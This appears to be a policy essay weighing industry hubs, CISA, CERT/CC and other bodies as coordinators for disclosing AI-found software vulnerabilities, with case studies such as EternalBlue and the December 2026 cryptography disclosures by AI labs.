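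Much more money has gone into AI-found vulnerabilities in open-source software. According to Chainguard, many of them turn up when a company tells a model to break into the company's own running application. The attack often passes through an open-source library that the company didn't write and that perhaps nobody has maintained for years. The company then has a working exploit for somebody else's code and needs somewhere to send it.

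Three industry projects offer to take it. A fourth body, the Frontier Model Forum, deals with flaws in the AI models themselves.

| | Who runs it | Who pays | Who learns of a flaw first, after the finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | The Linux Foundation, through a shared response team | Members, with seed money from a Linux Foundation fund | The response team, then the project's maintainers |
| Athena | Chainguard | Chainguard, which sells fixed versions of open-source libraries | Chainguard, then coalition members and security partners |
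| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | IBM and Red Hat, and customers through annual subscriptions | IBM and Red Hat, then selected customers |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | An industry-supported nonprofit | AI companies | The companies that signed |

Athena's members submit flaws through an encrypted portal. According to Chainguard's *Athena*, the company removes duplicates, traces when each flaw entered the code and checks whether the newest version already fixes it. It then builds a repaired version, which members can use for 30 days before the flaw becomes public. Security and network companies also receive the details so they can block attacks on unpatched systems. Akrites handles disclosure with the original project if the flaw is in the latest version of a library, and Chainguard handles it if only older versions are vulnerable.

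Chainguard had strong commercial reasons to run the whole process itself, but it handed over the work of dealing with maintainers to a foundation. Chainguard's *Expanding Athena* says this work belongs "somewhere neutral". The company thinks volunteers will deal more readily with a foundation.

Akrites normally validates a report and prepares a patch before it discloses anything, which worried some of the volunteers it means to help. On July 31, 2026, in a mailing-list thread titled *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, the open-source developer Eli Schwartz wrote that he had heard Akrites would declare itself "maintainer of last resort" and publish its own fixed version if a project was too slow. Wheeler (2026) referred him to the launch announcement, in which the Linux Foundation promises to return fixes to each project on the maintainers' terms, and to act as maintainer of last resort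 only for critical packages that have no active maintainer. That promise is clear enough for healthy and abandoned projects, but Akrites and a volunteer who rarely answers email might still disagree about what "active" means.

Lightwell is the most openly commercial of the hubs. Red Hat and IBM announced it in May with a $5 billion commitment. The cheaper tier, Lightwell Network, gives subscribers a catalogue of repaired libraries, which had more than 6,500 at the commercial launch. The other tier lets approved customers submit flaws and request fixes under embargo. Red Hat at first opened it only to financial companies, but by November Red Hat's *Lightwell* described it as available to "eligible organizations". Red Hat submits its fixes to the original projects, so non-subscribers can benefit later.

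Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, share information about AI flaws under a March 2025 agreement. The agreement covers ways to defeat a model's safeguards, people trying to attack or steal models, and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 the companies had shared collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and that the exchange had helped them improve safety. The Forum gave no count of flaws shared or fixed. It planned to extend the arrangement to outsiders, starting with other frontier AI companies rather than independent researchers.

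### Whether the private sector is already doing the job

"There's no need for the government to step in here," Alex Stamos of Corridor told Cybersecurity Dive. Corridor belongs to Athena, so Stamos has a stake in the question, but he also argues for restaffing CISA, which suggests that he isn't simply defending industry. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, said it was unclear why the country needed a separate clearinghouse when the government could use existing structures and give them more resources. His doubt counts against creating Gold Eagle but not against government hosting in general, since CISA's disclosure program is one of those existing structures.

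The hubs' figures partly support Stamos. Chainguard said that by early July, Athena had taken in more than 20,000 findings and shipped over 2,000 patches across 500 projects. Few new government programs could match that pace. But Chainguard shipped those patches to its own registry, which it called the easy half of the work. The harder half is getting fixes into the original projects, where they also protect people who don't use Chainguard's registry. Athena began its disclosures on September 28, twelve weeks after the July count.

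Chainguard also promised to publish three measures: the median time from finding to fix, the share of fixes that need no human work, and the share that original projects accept. It told buyers to ignore any operator that boasted about the size of its pool. The figure it now displays for Athena is itself a pool size, 21,175 "validated zero days", meaning confirmed flaws that were not yet public. It doesn't show how many of those flaws the original projects have fixed.

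However, Varun Badhwar, who runs Endor Labs, a founding member of Akrites, said in June that maintainers and companies had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of validated open-source vulnerabilities found in recent months. The private sector is clearly good at finding flaws and protecting its own customers, but it has yet to show that it can get flaws fixed for everyone else.

### Capture by suppliers

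Companies that pay for a coordinator may end up controlling it. Akrites gets its seed money from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund. In March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants, which Alpha-Omega helps manage, from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Several of these companies sell both models that find flaws and products built on the code that contains those flaws. Even without a corrupt order, a response team could give a large donor one more extension or decide that an awkward class of flaw was out of scope.

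Defenders of Akrites can point out that its members have different interests. JPMorganChase and Citi mainly need other people's software to be safe, and JPMorganChase's security chief, Pat Opet, wants Akrites to measure success by how many systems install a patch rather than how many patches it publishes. A software company that delayed a fix would be delaying it for fellow members. Open-source code is also public, so outsiders can see when a fix arrived and ask why it took so long. A finder who suspects a cover-up can go to another coordinator or publish the vulnerability.

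These replies are convincing for open-source software but much weaker for AI models. Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model or check that its developer has fixed a flaw. The members of the Frontier Model Forum are all companies with the same reasons to avoid embarrassment, and the signatories include no banks or hospitals that could press for faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central coordinator needs governance that competing interests can trust, but they don't specify it. Funding from several kinds of sources would help, as would having someone other than the coordinator settle disputes, such as the independent adjudication panel at a 2024 red-teaming event. Until an outside coordinator for AI flaws has safeguards like these, the risk of capture is a good reason not to leave coordination to developers alone.

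### Early notice for members

Athena's members can run repaired software for 30 days while everyone else runs the vulnerable version. Lightwell's selected customers can also get fixes under embargo. A rural hospital that belongs to neither runs the same flawed software as a large bank but learns of the flaw later.

Chainguard argues in its defence that attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. In its own experiments, it has seen a published advisory turned into a working exploit in under an hour. If everyone gets the patch at once, attackers get it too, and they can exploit the flaw before slow organisations have fixed it. Chainguard therefore shares the patch early with organisations it can vet and hold to an embargo. It also says that a hospital with one IT worker can benefit without joining anything, because Athena's network and security partners can block the attack for the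 hospital.

This is a good defence of early notice, which other coordinators also give. CISA gets affected users to apply mitigations before disclosure, and a long-standing private mailing list gives Linux distributions time to prepare their packages. But that defence doesn't justify choosing recipients by what they buy. A small water utility may be able to keep a secret but have no budget for a subscription. Network partners' help reaches it only if its traffic or security software happens to go through one of them.

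A public host could choose early recipients based on how much harm an attack on them would cause, though Gold Eagle hasn't yet shown that it will. A nonprofit could adopt the same test, and Akrites has promised to help critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can strike. If Akrites offers that help to non-members on equal terms, most of this objection would no longer apply to it. The objection would still apply to Athena and Lightwell, because their operators earn their income from customers.

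### Several hubs, one flaw

In the mailing-list thread about GNOME, Albert Veli worried that Akrites duplicated the distributions' private list and could split the community into parallel processes. Perron (2026), who directs the Akrites response team, agreed with an earlier reply that the two work at different stages. Akrites receives and validates reports, prepares fixes and arranges disclosure, while the distributions on the list join only at the end. Perron added that Akrites meant to use existing disclosure processes and was already exploring how to connect with the distributions.

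In Luta Security's post on Gold Eagle, Katie Moussouris divides the hubs similarly: Akrites coordinates disclosure, Athena organises findings and Lightwell sells the fix. She says Gold Eagle overlaps with all three, so it may have added to the duplicated effort it was meant to prevent. Lorenc told Cybersecurity Dive that he and the other organisers hope to work with the government and each other, and that he expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order."

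The hubs have reasons to cooperate. Chainguard, Cisco and JPMorganChase belong to both Akrites and Athena, and IBM and Red Hat have joined Akrites. But two banks could still find the same vulnerability and report it to different hubs, one to Athena and the other to Lightwell. Each hub might then build its own fix and set its own embargo, and whichever published first would expose the other's customers. The number of pairs of hubs that have to agree on fixes and embargoes grows quickly, from six with four hubs to 66 with twelve.

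Chainguard expects the market to settle on a few large hubs. It argues that a single pool of unpublished exploits would be a "skeleton key for the whole internet" and that dozens of pools would be unmanageable. As a large operator, Chainguard has an interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning is sound and also applies to Gold Eagle. With several hubs, one breach exposes fewer flaws, provided that the hubs can check for duplicates and agree on disclosure dates, and a shared way to do both matters more than having a single host.

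### Without a public mandate

Nobody appointed these bodies to protect the public, and they can decide what to work on. Akrites covers critical open-source projects, and Lightwell works on what its customers request within an approved scope. Somebody who finds a vulnerability in a hospital's proprietary scanner has no obvious way to report it through either. A federal coordinator may also turn down cases, but Congress can call in its director to explain.

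Supporters of outside hosting reply that a coordinator can involve the government without being part of it. The Linux Foundation says Akrites will coordinate with government efforts, and the Disclosure Coordination Center would send reports to agencies that needed them. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) says its developers may brief agencies voluntarily, with both sides agreeing on what is useful to share. A company with alarming news may decide not to share it, but Gold Eagle has the same weakness because it is also voluntary.

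The mandate matters more for AI flaws, where paying customers are scarcer. A bank will subscribe to a service that repairs the libraries it runs, but it is harder to see who would subscribe on behalf of a teenager who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot. An independent finder who discovers a flaw like that in several companies' models has few ways to reach a coordinator. One now runs through FLARE-AI into VINCE, and the case would be handled by staff at CERT/CC, which is outside government but receives federal money.

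## The case for government funding with an outside operator

Under the third position, the government funds the coordinator, but an outside organization runs it and holds the reports. Public funding makes sense because safer software also benefits people who will never subscribe to a repair service. The operator should have no power to regulate suppliers or prosecute finders, and no intelligence mission that could make use of unfixed flaws.

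Supporters think this arrangement avoids the main weakness of each alternative. A coordinator with public money doesn't have to sell early notice or please large donors, and it can take cases that no customer would pay for. With an outside operator, the finder also doesn't have to report directly to an agency that could use the report against somebody. The 2024 memo on dual-use capabilities ranked this arrangement second. The drawback is that the sponsor may decide to do the work itself, as CISA did in September 2026.

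### How CERT/CC came about

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It infected the same machines repeatedly until they were too slow to use. The usual estimate is that the Morris worm reached about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those connected. Programmers at several universities soon worked out how to stop it, but they had trouble telling others because many sites had disconnected from the network that carried their email.

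Within weeks, the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had funded the internet's forerunner, paid Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute to set up a permanent contact point. The new team, then called the Computer Emergency Response Team, took calls about attacks and put callers in touch with experts. Attacks often exploited flaws that suppliers had not fixed, so the team also began to pass on reports of flaws. The institute worked for the Pentagon but belonged to a university, which probably made the institute easier to deal with for the academics who had fought the worm.

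### The contract behind it

The institute is a federally funded research and development center, a type of organisation the government sponsors for long-term research that neither its own staff nor an ordinary contractor could do as well. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory is another. The Defense Department has sponsored the institute since 1984, and Carnegie Mellon operates it under contract. Agencies outside the Defense Department can also pay for work there, which is how CISA came to sponsor VINCE.

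Federal procurement rules have traditionally limited a sponsoring agreement to five years at a time. Before renewing it, the sponsor reviews whether it still needs the center and whether someone else could do the work. The agreement must also include terms for winding up the center if the sponsor decides to leave.

Under the same rules, the center can see sensitive government and company data that an ordinary contractor cannot. In return, it must act in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest and not compete with private companies for most federal contracts. A software company can therefore show CERT/CC an unfixed flaw without worrying that the institute sells a rival product.

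But the rules also require the center to disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. The contract determines how far that duty extends to individual case files, and a finder can't easily check. The institute's main sponsor is the department that contains the NSA, and the institute's research on unmasking users of the Tor anonymity network ended up helping the FBI. CERT/CC has no intelligence mission of its own, but it is less separate from agencies with one than this model ideally requires.

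### CISA takes its cases in-house

In October 2024, long before Gold Eagle existed, CISA proposed a vulnerability reporting form on its own website, in a notice titled *Agency Information Collection Activities* (CISA, 2024). It expected each report to take ten minutes and 2,725 people to use the form each year, or about 11 every working day. By early July 2026, Chainguard's Athena alone had taken in more than seven times as many findings as the number of people CISA had expected in a year.

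Poireault lists the reasons CISA gave for the change when it opened VINCE-NT on September 17, 2026. The new platform has a simpler form, better tools for picking out urgent reports, more automation in publishing advisories, stronger support for cases with many parties, and statistics that help the agency's disclosure team track its cases. In principle, Carnegie Mellon could have added all of these to VINCE if CISA had paid for them.

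Another of CISA's reasons depends more on who runs the platform. The agency said the move would let it connect disclosure cases with its internal tools and processes. For example, an analyst might compare a new report with what CISA already knows about attacks in progress. Doing this on a university's system would require giving the university that information or copying reports back and forth. CISA's team can also now change the platform without negotiating with an outside operator.

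CISA also described the new system as more secure. French asked a spokesperson about the security improvements and the use of automation but had received no answer when her article appeared. Finders therefore had little basis for comparing the two hosts' security, which matters a great deal to anyone reporting an unfixed flaw.

CISA planned to move open cases over several weeks, with a case coordinator telling participants when each would move. It expected the closed cases left on VINCE to remain available "for the foreseeable future". Users had two months to switch before the November 17 cut-off. They also had to learn some new terms, because CISA now calls a vendor a "supplier", a product a "component" and a finder a "reporter". The platform's entries on whether a product is affected are closer than VINCE's to the CVE record format and the Common Security Advisory Framework, a standard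 for machine-readable advisories.

It is harder to tell what finders and suppliers thought of the move. Neither French nor Poireault quotes any of them, and Katie Moussouris praised the trust that CERT/CC had built before the new platform opened, not after. The best evidence would be how many reports each platform receives now that finders can choose, and how many finders use both.

CISA took on this work while it was losing staff. By November it had lost about a third of its workforce under Trump, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). Five weeks after the launch, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who had helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws, was leaving.

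### What CERT/CC still does

CERT/CC continued to coordinate its own cases. The day before the cut-off, it published *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (CERT/CC, 2026), about a flaw that the researcher Tomas Illuminati had reported. Apple's file system can treat two spellings of a file name as the same, such as one with the German letter "ß" and one with "ss", but some programs compare the names character by character and treat them as different. An attacker could use the second spelling to get past a program's checks and overwrite a file that the program was supposed to protect.

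The flaw affected several unrelated products, including archive software and programming tools, and each needed its own fix. CERT/CC notified Apple on May 20, two Apache groups a week later and other projects in June. The Apache Commons project denied that its code was at fault but offered to help build a feature that would help other developers avoid the problem. CERT/CC published that reply alongside the other suppliers' entries. It also listed CVE identifiers for individual products and a tracking number for the general type of flaw.

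CERT/CC recommends using a coordinator for cases like this one, which took about six months from the first notice to publication. CERT/CC kept handling it during the weeks when CISA was moving its own cases out. But the case began in May, so it doesn't show how many new reports CERT/CC will attract now that CISA has a separate platform.

CERT/CC also maintains methods that other coordinators can use. These include the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a framework for deciding which flaws to deal with first, and Vultron, a protocol meant to let different organisations' disclosure processes work together. Until September, CERT/CC and CISA cases were on one platform. Since the split between VINCE and VINCE-NT, the two organisations may receive separate reports of the same flaw, which makes Vultron more useful.

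### NASA and the pilots' reports

Aviation has used a similar division of labour for about fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction about how low they could fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

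The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program in 1975 and promised some immunity to people who used it. But the FAA could suspend the licence of any pilot who admitted a mistake, so it decided that people would report more freely to another organization. It chose NASA, which knew about aviation and had no power to discipline pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA provides most of its funding, and a contractor runs it for NASA.

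The process works roughly as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes what went wrong on a form. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may call the reporter with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as proof of submission. It then removes identifying details from the report.
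4. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it. Many of the reports that analysts study in full go into a public database, without names.

The reporter gets two kinds of protection. First, a federal regulation stops the FAA from using these reports to punish people, except reports about accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities. Second, when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still make a formal finding, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent, it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found another violation by the same person in the previous five years.

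NASA at first received a few hundred reports a month. In recent years it has received around 100,000 a year, and the total has passed two million. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

Those numbers don't show how much the choice of host contributed, because immunity also gives pilots a reason to report. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude may avoid a suspension by filing a report. The FAA had offered immunity before NASA took over, and its decision to bring NASA in anyway suggests that it didn't think immunity was enough. But the FAA ran the program alone for only about a year, which is too short for a good comparison.

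The design is also easier to use in aviation than in software. The FAA could promise to waive penalties because it imposed them. A researcher who finds an AI flaw often worries more about the developer than about the government, and a federal agency can't simply waive a company's right to ban or sue the researcher. NASA can remove the names from a report and publish a useful account of what happened, but a disclosure coordinator has to keep the technical details secret while it negotiates with suppliers, sometimes for months.

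NASA is a federal agency, so its success is stronger evidence for keeping reports away from the regulator than for keeping them outside government. By that standard, CISA is a better host than Treasury, which has a bank regulator inside it. CISA has little power over private suppliers, although Congress decided in 2022 that infrastructure companies must report serious attacks to the agency, and gave it the power to subpoena those that don't.

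### The AI information-sharing center

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Organisations in many industries already use such bodies to warn one another about attacks. Most are nonprofits that their members fund and run, like the one for banks. The one for state and local governments was closer to government funding with an outside operator. A nonprofit, the Center for Internet Security, ran it with substantial funding from CISA until the agency ended their agreement in September 2025. The nonprofit then turned to membership fees.

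Under the Action Plan, the Department of Homeland Security would lead the AI-ISAC, working with the National Cyber Director's office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The AI-ISAC would share information about threats to AI security across critical infrastructure. But the plan didn't settle who would operate or fund it. The department could hire a nonprofit, following the CERT/CC model, or use its own staff, which would be more like Gold Eagle.

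An AI-ISAC might not coordinate disclosures. ISACs mainly circulate warnings among their members, and a member such as a power company usually can't fix a flaw in a model, so a coordinator would still have to handle the report. An AI-ISAC would also need a way to take reports from outsiders, because an independent researcher might not qualify for membership.

The Action Plan set no opening date for the AI-ISAC. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Wiley Rein's September 2026 survey of federal, state and private initiatives that companies could consider, does not include it. This suggests that the AI-ISAC was not yet a practical option more than a year after the administration proposed it. Gold Eagle now does part of its intended job by sending infrastructure operators information about AI-found vulnerabilities, but it does not replace sharing information about attacks on AI models themselves.

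### Whether the operator is independent in name only

A critic of the third position could argue that CERT/CC was never very independent. CERT/CC's reporting form still carries CISA's name. In February 2026, the White House budget office approved a CISA request to collect information from the public, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves CISA CVD Program ICR* (2026). The approval covered VINCE and CERT/CC's database of vulnerability notes, both on the university's website. Federal agencies generally need this approval before asking the public a standard set of questions, so for this purpose the government treated the university's pages as part of a CISA program. Seven months later, CISA moved its casework to its own platform.

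The critic is right that the operator can't make its sponsor stay. But CISA took only its own cases, and CERT/CC told users they could still contact its staff and use the old portal. That would have been less likely if CERT/CC had been a CISA office. CERT/CC had also kept coordinating disclosures after a similar change in 2003, when the Department of Homeland Security worked with it to create US-CERT, a government team that took on much of the national work of responding to attacks.

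The power to end a contract is also different from control over individual cases. A finder who reports to CERT/CC today deals with university staff, who decide whether to accept the case and whom to notify. CISA can't change that for an existing report by opening a new platform. The institute's duty to disclose information to its sponsor weakens this separation, but a finder worried about regulators or prosecutors still benefits somewhat from it.

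A sponsor may also have its own reasons to leave the operator alone. If the FAA brought pilots' reports back in-house, it would risk losing many of them. CISA evidently expects finders to keep reporting after its move. If many go to CERT/CC instead, CISA will have a reason to support an outside operator again, as long as CERT/CC still has enough money and staff to take the work.

Congress could offer firmer protection. After the 2025 contract crisis in the CVE program, lawmakers planned to write CISA's role in that program into law, according to *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Such a law can stop a sponsor from neglecting a program, but it wouldn't necessarily protect an outside operator from CISA. To protect the operator, Congress would have to guarantee it several years of funding, require long notice before the sponsor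 withdraws, and specify who keeps the unpublished reports.

Officials have warned that strict rules could make it harder for the CVE program to adapt, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*. The same concern applies to disclosure coordinators. If Congress had designed one in 2024 around CISA's estimate of 2,725 reports a year, the design would already be out of date. But rules about funding, notice and custody needn't specify how the operator sorts reports or which software it uses.

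Custody of the reports is the most urgent of the three, because a finder can't take back a report after the host changes. CISA's past cases remain on a university system under an assurance with no end date, and CERT/CC still holds unpublished reports that finders chose to send to it. A contract could require the operator to ask the finder before transferring an open case to a new host, and to delete the report if the finder refuses and no supplier still needs it.

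## Whether finders will trust the host with an unfixed flaw

Until a patch is out, a good flaw report can also be used as instructions for an attack, so a finder has reason to ask what the host might do with it and who else might get it. People worry most that a federal host would let intelligence agencies use the flaw. Some also fear that an agency would take legal action against the finder based on the report, or that someone would steal it from the host. Moving the coordinator outside government helps a good deal with the worry about intelligence agencies, somewhat with the legal risk, and little with theft.

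### How US agencies decide whether to keep a flaw

American intelligence agencies, the military and the FBI use software flaws to break into computers. Each flaw they keep secret leaves everyone else who runs the software exposed. Since 2010 the government has had a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (an "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision). In November 2017 the White House published an unclassified charter for it, saying the public would have confidence in the process only if the people running it were accountable.

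Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board. The Defense Department's seat includes the NSA, and the Justice Department's includes the FBI. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) are also members, as are Homeland Security, State, Commerce, Energy, Treasury and the White House budget office. The NSA acts as the board's secretariat. A case goes roughly like this:

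1. An agency learns of a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. It tells the secretariat and recommends either disclosing the flaw or restricting knowledge of it.
2. The secretariat informs the other members. Any agency with a stake has five business days to agree or object.
3. If the agencies can't reach a consensus, the board votes. An agency on the losing side can appeal within the White House.
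4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the supplier, within seven business days where possible. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

The charter also lets the government choose options in between, such as warning allied governments through classified channels or telling people how to protect themselves without describing the flaw.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these defensive concerns against the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations and criminal investigations, including whether the agencies have another way to get the same result. It also considers how relations with companies and foreign governments would change if they learned that Washington had known about the flaw. The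 charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding interest in using the flaw, but it gives the criteria no weights, so two boards could apply them honestly and reach opposite decisions.

Outsiders have few figures for checking the results. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws to suppliers or the public in fiscal year 2023. The government had first considered ten of them in earlier years, so the reconsiderations do sometimes change the outcome, but the suppliers of those ten had waited for months or years. ODNI could not report how many of the 39 had been patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

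The US government disclosed 39 zero-day vulnerabilities in 2023, but the number it kept is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it disclosed most of the flaws the board saw or only a small part. By law, ODNI should have published appendices with the disclosure figures going back to 2018, but only 2023 was available when Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* appeared.

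Most flaws that independent finders report should never reach the board. The charter exempts flaws found through security researchers' work or incident response, if the intention is to disclose them quickly. It also treats a flaw as publicly known once the supplier is aware of it, so a finder can take it out of the process by telling the supplier first. Many federal agencies also promise, in policies based on a CISA template, to use reports about their own systems only for defence.

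The exemption is limited. It depends on someone's intention to disclose the flaw, and a case with dozens of suppliers can take months. It means the board won't vote on keeping the flaw, but it doesn't guarantee that no agency will use the flaw while the supplier works on a patch, and an intelligence agency may need only a few days of access. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also told Dark Reading in 2017 that a flaw the government obtains under a non-disclosure agreement can avoid the process altogether. Such agreements are reportedly common in this field.

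### EternalBlue

The best-known case of a government keeping a flaw secret involves EternalBlue, a tool the NSA built to exploit a hole in Windows file sharing. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of the NSA's hacking tools. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, reportedly after the NSA warned the company, and the group published EternalBlue a month later.

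In May 2017 hackers working for North Korea, according to the US government, put the EternalBlue exploit into WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The next month Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack that started in Ukraine and spread to shipping and drug companies around the world. The Washington Times (2017) and *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure* (Henderson, 2017) both linked the White House's release of the equities charter that November to concern about such losses.

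No outside finder had reported the flaw behind EternalBlue to a government coordinator. The NSA had its own exploit and kept it. People still cite the case against federal hosting, and it does show that the agency was willing to leave a hole open for years in software that most American offices used, and that it could not keep the exploit secret. It also shows how slowly users patch, since WannaCry struck two months after the fix came out. A host with no use for the flaw would have had no reason to delay telling Microsoft. This is the strongest argument for keeping intelligence agencies away from a coordinator's files.

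### What this means for Gold Eagle

Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security, the departments behind Gold Eagle, all have seats on the equities board. Treasury also had to consult the NSA when setting up the clearinghouse. That doesn't show that NSA analysts can read the reports, but a finder would reasonably want to know whether they can.

The charter's exemption should cover a flaw that a researcher reports to Gold Eagle to get it fixed. But the equities process was designed for flaws like those Gold Eagle discovers itself. Officials might argue that the exemption covers these flaws too, because they are meant for quick disclosure, though the charter was written in 2017 with researchers and incident responders in mind, not a federal program that finds flaws in bulk.

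The board is unlikely to decide formally on each flaw, because it disclosed 39 in a year and AI models now turn up thousands. The more realistic danger is that someone with access picks out a few valuable ones. The administration could do a lot to address this by promising that nothing Gold Eagle receives or finds will go to the board, that no intelligence agency can browse Gold Eagle's cases, and that an inspector general will check the access logs. Officials made no such promise in The Record's account of the launch briefing.

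### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

A much bigger test of whether finders will trust the government became public on December 5, 2026. In a joint statement that day, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each company, while testing models it had not released, had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The newer "post-quantum" standards use different mathematics, so the weaknesses don't affect them. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Both had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

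*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been in talks since the summer with the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The companies told the agencies that they were progressing faster than expected, and that they hadn't broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei did not name Gold Eagle among the recipients, so the most consequential AI-found weaknesses of the year apparently bypassed it.

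On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office gave the first public notice that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had heard about the discovery through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that it was new and valid but would not name the algorithms, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He said questions about the secrecy were "for NSA."

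An ally received a classified warning, and the public received advice that left out the flaw itself. This closely resembles the middle options in the equities charter. It is not publicly known whether the board was involved.

Accounts conflict on what the government asked for in return. VandeHei reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause this line of research, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. Citing Reuters, Constantin (2026) reported in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work, and that future rules could require security clearances and give the NSA a first look at findings. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) attributed the plan to two people familiar with the matter. Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that on December 8 the NSA pushed back on reports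 that it had requested a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned restricting access to the findings and tightening security, but did not mention a pause.

This case is encouraging for supporters of a federal coordinator. Two rival companies took a very dangerous finding to the government without any known legal compulsion, and it stayed secret for months. VandeHei argues that only the NSA, among federal agencies, has the skill and staff to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. No single supplier can patch a mathematical weakness, so banks, browser makers and hospitals all have to replace the algorithm. A warning from the NSA can get them to start, but a notice from a foundation probably wouldn't.

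Supporters of an outside coordinator can argue that, if the accounts of a pause are right, the recipient of the report tried to control the finder's next research after receiving it. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) describes objections from large companies and independent experts, who think such controls would harm national security. A first-look rule would also take away the finder's choice of host for this kind of flaw. Few foreign cryptographers could get an American security clearance.

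Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses "have always existed," and the NSA employs a great many mathematicians who might have found them. Soghoian (2026) concedes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that only people with access to classified information can say. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new is weak evidence that the NSA did not know, because the agency would not necessarily have told even a close ally. Whether or not the suspicion is correct, a cryptographer who thinks the NSA may be exploiting a weakness has little reason to report it there.

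The secrecy also caused problems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, named no algorithms in its brief statement, and outsiders started guessing. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which methods the NSA's guidance told operators to remove and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described cybersecurity experts struggling to work out how serious the threat was. An embargo is a poor compromise if specialists can narrow down the answer from official advice while ordinary users learn only that something is wrong.

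An independent operator might have handled the publication better, for instance by briefing academic cryptographers and letting them explain the risk. It could not have stopped the government from asking for a pause, because the labs told the government directly. Unlike most finders, the labs deal regularly with Washington and have a lot to lose from hiding something of this size, so their willingness to report is weak evidence of what an independent researcher would do.

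### The government's power over the finder

The labs had recently seen how much power the government had over them. The June order took Anthropic's models offline within three weeks of the release of one of them, Claude Fable 5. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased ones more thoroughly than the public knew. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime.

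The order is evidence of the government's power, but nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic lost access to its models because it had reported a flaw. But a report of an AI-found vulnerability also reveals something about the model. Unlike a bug hunter working by hand, a company that sends Gold Eagle 500 serious holes in a week shows the government that it has a very capable hacking tool, which the government might then decide is too dangerous to release.

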